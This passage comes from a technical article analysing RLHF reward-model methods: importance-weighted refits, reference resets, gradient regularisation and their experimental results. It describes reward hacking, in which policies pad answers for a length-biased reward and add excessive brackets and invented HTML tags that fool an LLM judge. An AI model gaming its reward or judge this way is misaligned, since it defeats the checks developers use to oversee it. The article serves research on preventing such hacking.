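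In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reimplementation of that method did worse than PPO without retraining in three of four comparisons, including 57.1% against 62.9% on summarisation with Pythia 1B, a small open language model. So retraining on the policy's current answers isn't enough if the labels don't add new information about quality.

### Why unlimited old data may not be enough

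The same paper proposes a way to refit the reward model without new labels. Its argument starts from the loss used to fit the reward model, which is an average over pairs of answers from the first policy, $\pi_1$. With unlimited comparisons, the fit converges to the reward model that best predicts preferences between those answers. Later in training, the policy $\pi_i$ gives different answers, and a different reward model generally predicts preferences between them best. The old fit does not converge to that model, however much old data there is, so both the fit and the policy gradient computed from it are inconsistent.

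This argument holds only if the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward. A reward model that could score each of the three answers independently would recover the true rewards, up to a constant, from comparisons of the starting policy's answers alone, because even 2% of unlimited data is enough.

Now suppose the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a weight. Plain, thorough and padded answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2. People choose between answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the true rewards. Most informative pairs from the starting policy compare a plain answer with a thorough one, and people usually prefer the thorough one, which is longer. The best-fitting weight is therefore positive, about 0.30, so padded answers score highest. A policy trained on this reward eventually pads every answer.

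At one point in training, 18% of the policy's answers are plain, 54% thorough and 28% padded. For pairs of these answers, the best weight on length is about −0.32. The original reward model now rewards length when it should penalize it, even though it was fitted to unlimited data with no labelling bias.

### Reweight the old comparisons

Importance weighting makes the old data stand in for new data. Each comparison between answers $y_a$ and $y_b$ gets the weight

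$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_a \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_a \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_b \mid x)}$$

which is how much more likely the pair is under the current policy than under the first one. People's preferences don't appear in the formula because they are assumed to be the same for a given pair, whichever policy produced it. Averaging the weighted loss over the old data gives, in expectation, the loss on new data.

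In the length example, a comparison between a thorough and a padded answer gets a weight of 27, and one between a plain and a thorough answer gets about 0.5. Refitting with these weights gives −0.32, the same value that fresh comparisons would have given. If the developers refit often enough, the policy settles where the best weight on length is zero. It then pads 11% of its answers and has a true reward of 0.692, the most that a length-only reward can achieve from this starting point.

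The corrected reward model is still wrong, because its weight of −0.32 ranks the plain answer above the thorough one. A policy trained to convergence on it would give only plain answers. Consistency means only that the fit approaches the best reward model of the chosen kind for the current policy, and that model may be far from the true reward.

With limited data, the weights are also very noisy. The paper's bound on the reward model's excess loss is proportional to the largest possible weight. Suppose two answers are each 106 tokens long, as in the paper's chatbot experiments, and every token is 10% more likely under the new policy. Their comparison would get a weight of about 600 million and outweigh the rest of the data.

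The paper therefore raises the weights to a small power in its language-model experiments, which reduces their variance but adds some bias. It then refits the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit it also resets the critic and makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, since the reward model should now be most accurate near the current policy.

A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters acted as the gold standard. It labelled the original comparisons and judged the final answers against reference answers.

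| Task and policy | PPO or GRPO | With correction, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summarisation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points, and each of the other rows reports a single run. The gain also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial language model, replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge. The extra rounds increased training time by 19%.

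### What explains the gain?

The main language-model experiments used an exponent of 0.001, which turns a weight of 600 million into 1.02. Almost every comparison therefore counted equally, as in ordinary reward modelling. The paper compares this choice to taking a geometric mean of the token-level ratios, but a geometric mean over 106 tokens would use an exponent of about 0.009.

Such small differences in weight are unlikely to account for a ten-point gain. The paper's ablations, each a single run on summarisation with Pythia 1B, suggest another explanation.

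| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the critic and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights, from combining the resets with the new reference, or from simply refitting the reward model, since a second fit may not repeat every accidental error of the first. They could also be partly chance, given how much separate runs differed. The natural control would be the full method with equal weights, but the reported runs don't include it.

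Varying the exponent doesn't settle the question either, since exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no clear trend. The best evidence for the weighting itself comes from a toy task with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model. Using the weights without flattening, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stagnated.

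Refitting every 10,000 samples did much worse than refitting every 100,000, although the theory recommends refitting after every policy update. The paper suggests this was because the newly reset critic was still inaccurate for much of each short round.

### Why would moving the reference help?

Moving the reference shouldn't help much, given the closed-form solution for the KL penalty. The first round ends at a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. Using that policy as the next reference multiplies it by the same factor again, so $i$ rounds give the same policy as one round with a penalty weight of $\beta/i$. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the true reward falls from 0.649 after one round to 0.596 after two and 0.427 after three.

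Yet the practical gains can be large. Ackermann and colleagues, including all three who wrote the 2025 paper, tested these *reference resets* with GRPO on summarisation. The win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a small Qwen model, but a larger Qwen model gained nothing. With Pythia 1B, the resets beat both a weaker penalty and a penalty lowered in steps to $\beta/i$.

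They think this happens because the resets change how training approaches an optimum. In a run with Pythia 1B, the norm of the policy gradient jumped after each reset and fell once the proxy reward had levelled off. The reward model's error in predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's current answers fell along with the norm. The proxy reward also became less sensitive to random changes in the policy's parameters. They conclude that long rounds lead the policy to flatter optima, where the reward model is more accurate.

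### From flat optima to accurate rewards

An optimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely lower the expected proxy reward. *Gradient regularisation* steers training towards flat optima by penalising the size of the gradient:

$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\kappa$ sets the strength. The gradient of the penalty is $\kappa H \nabla J$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. That matrix is far too large to compute for a language model, but one extra gradient at a slightly shifted set of parameters gives an approximation:

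$$H\nabla J \approx \frac{\nabla J(\theta + h\nabla J) - \nabla J(\theta)}{h}$$

Ackermann and colleagues use the same sampled answers for both gradients, which saves a lot of time but adds a little bias. In their mathematics runs, the method increased the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so each step took only about 1% longer.

Their argument that flatness improves reward accuracy starts from earlier work on supervised learning, which shows that penalising the gradient norm favours flat optima. They then argue that a flat optimum in parameter space implies that nearby actions rarely have very different proxy rewards. This step assumes a Gaussian policy, which picks a vector of numbers by adding normal noise with a fixed covariance to a learned mean. It also assumes that the proxy reward is smooth, so its slope can't change abruptly from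 one action to the next.

The third step assumes that the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions. Two actions within a distance $\delta$ then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If their proxy rewards differ by more than some larger amount $K$, the reward model must be wrong about that pair. When the policy produces such pairs with probability $P$, the reward model's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

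$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.013.

Language models don't satisfy these assumptions. Their actions are sequences of tokens, with no obvious distance between them, and adding the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but concede that on reasoning problems the true reward may still change abruptly from one answer to the next.

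The inequality also gives only a lower limit on the loss, so avoiding sharp pairs removes only one source of error. For example, a reward model whose score rises gently with every extra sentence has no sharp pairs, even if it badly overrates long answers.

### When the judge is easy to fool

One experiment replaced the exact check on GSM8K with a judge, a Qwen 2.5 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The judge received the problem, the correct solution and the policy's answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The accuracies below still come from an exact check.

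| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact check, no regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Exact check, gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues observed policies adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge even though the judge had the correct solution. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, although it had reduced accuracy or made little difference with the exact check. Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty.

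The comparison with the KL penalty deserves some caution. The results for the larger policy don't include the spread across runs. The strengths of both regularisers came from other experiments and weren't tuned for this task. The KL penalty was also part of the loss, where GRPO's usual estimator gives the gradient of the reversed divergence and restrains the policy less than intended. In separate chatbot experiments with tuned strengths, gradient regularisation still did better, but mostly by smaller margins: 18.5% against 16.9%, 29.2% against 27.6%, and 59.2% against 52.8% for three policy sizes.

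Improving the reward helped more than improving the regulariser. Both policies did better with the exact check and no regularisation than with the judge and gradient regularisation.

Ackermann and colleagues also trained on a harder set of mathematics problems with exact checks. Without regularisation, accuracy on the easiest fifth of the problems kept rising after step 250, but accuracy on each of the other four fifths fell. They describe this as a kind of reward hacking, but it doesn't look like exploitation, because the check was correct and accuracy fell on most of the problems. Gradient regularisation prevented the decline, which suggests that it stabilises training in general. This may also explain some of its advantage with a learned reward.

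### The gradient norm as a warning sign

In the judge experiment, the gradient norm rose as accuracy collapsed. Developers can track this norm without labels, so they might use it to warn of a collapse.

The three-answer example shows the same pattern at first. Under natural-gradient training, the norm of the proxy gradient rises from 0.15 at the start to 0.29 at $t = 2$, while padding spreads. It then falls below 0.01 by $t = 8$, when more than 99% of answers are padded. The policy is then at a very flat optimum, with a true reward near zero. The norm rises even with correct rewards, from 0.14 to 0.18 over the first two units of time, because the policy passes through a stage where its probability is split between plain and thorough answers.

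Ackermann and colleagues also warn, in general terms, that their method could cause reward hacking if the proxy reward has flat but wrong optima, and that a low gradient norm would then be misleading. They did not see this in their experiments. A sudden rise in the norm is therefore a reason to label a batch of current answers, but the next audit should go ahead even if the norm falls.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

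| Symptom | Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward falls as proxy reward rises | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then strengthen the KL penalty | Slower improvement | The best policy within reach may be barely better than the first |
| An exact check is reliable, but the penalty holds accuracy down | Weaken or drop the KL penalty | Less protection | The check has a loophole |
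| Reward models disagree about answers that are becoming common | Conservative scores | Several reward models, or an uncertainty estimate | Shared errors remain, and rare good answers lose reward |
| Several rewards stop helping at different levels | Constraints at the proxy points | True-reward measurements and often extra runs | Thresholds are slightly off, or training is unstable |
| The reward model misranks current answers | Fresh comparisons and a refit | Labels, and a new critic if there is one | Raters share the error, or the refit overcorrects |
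| The same, with no budget for labels | Reweighted old comparisons | Refitting the reward model | The old data contain too few relevant answers |
| The gradient norm jumps and labelled accuracy falls | Gradient regularisation | A second gradient per update | The policy settles at a flat but wrong optimum |
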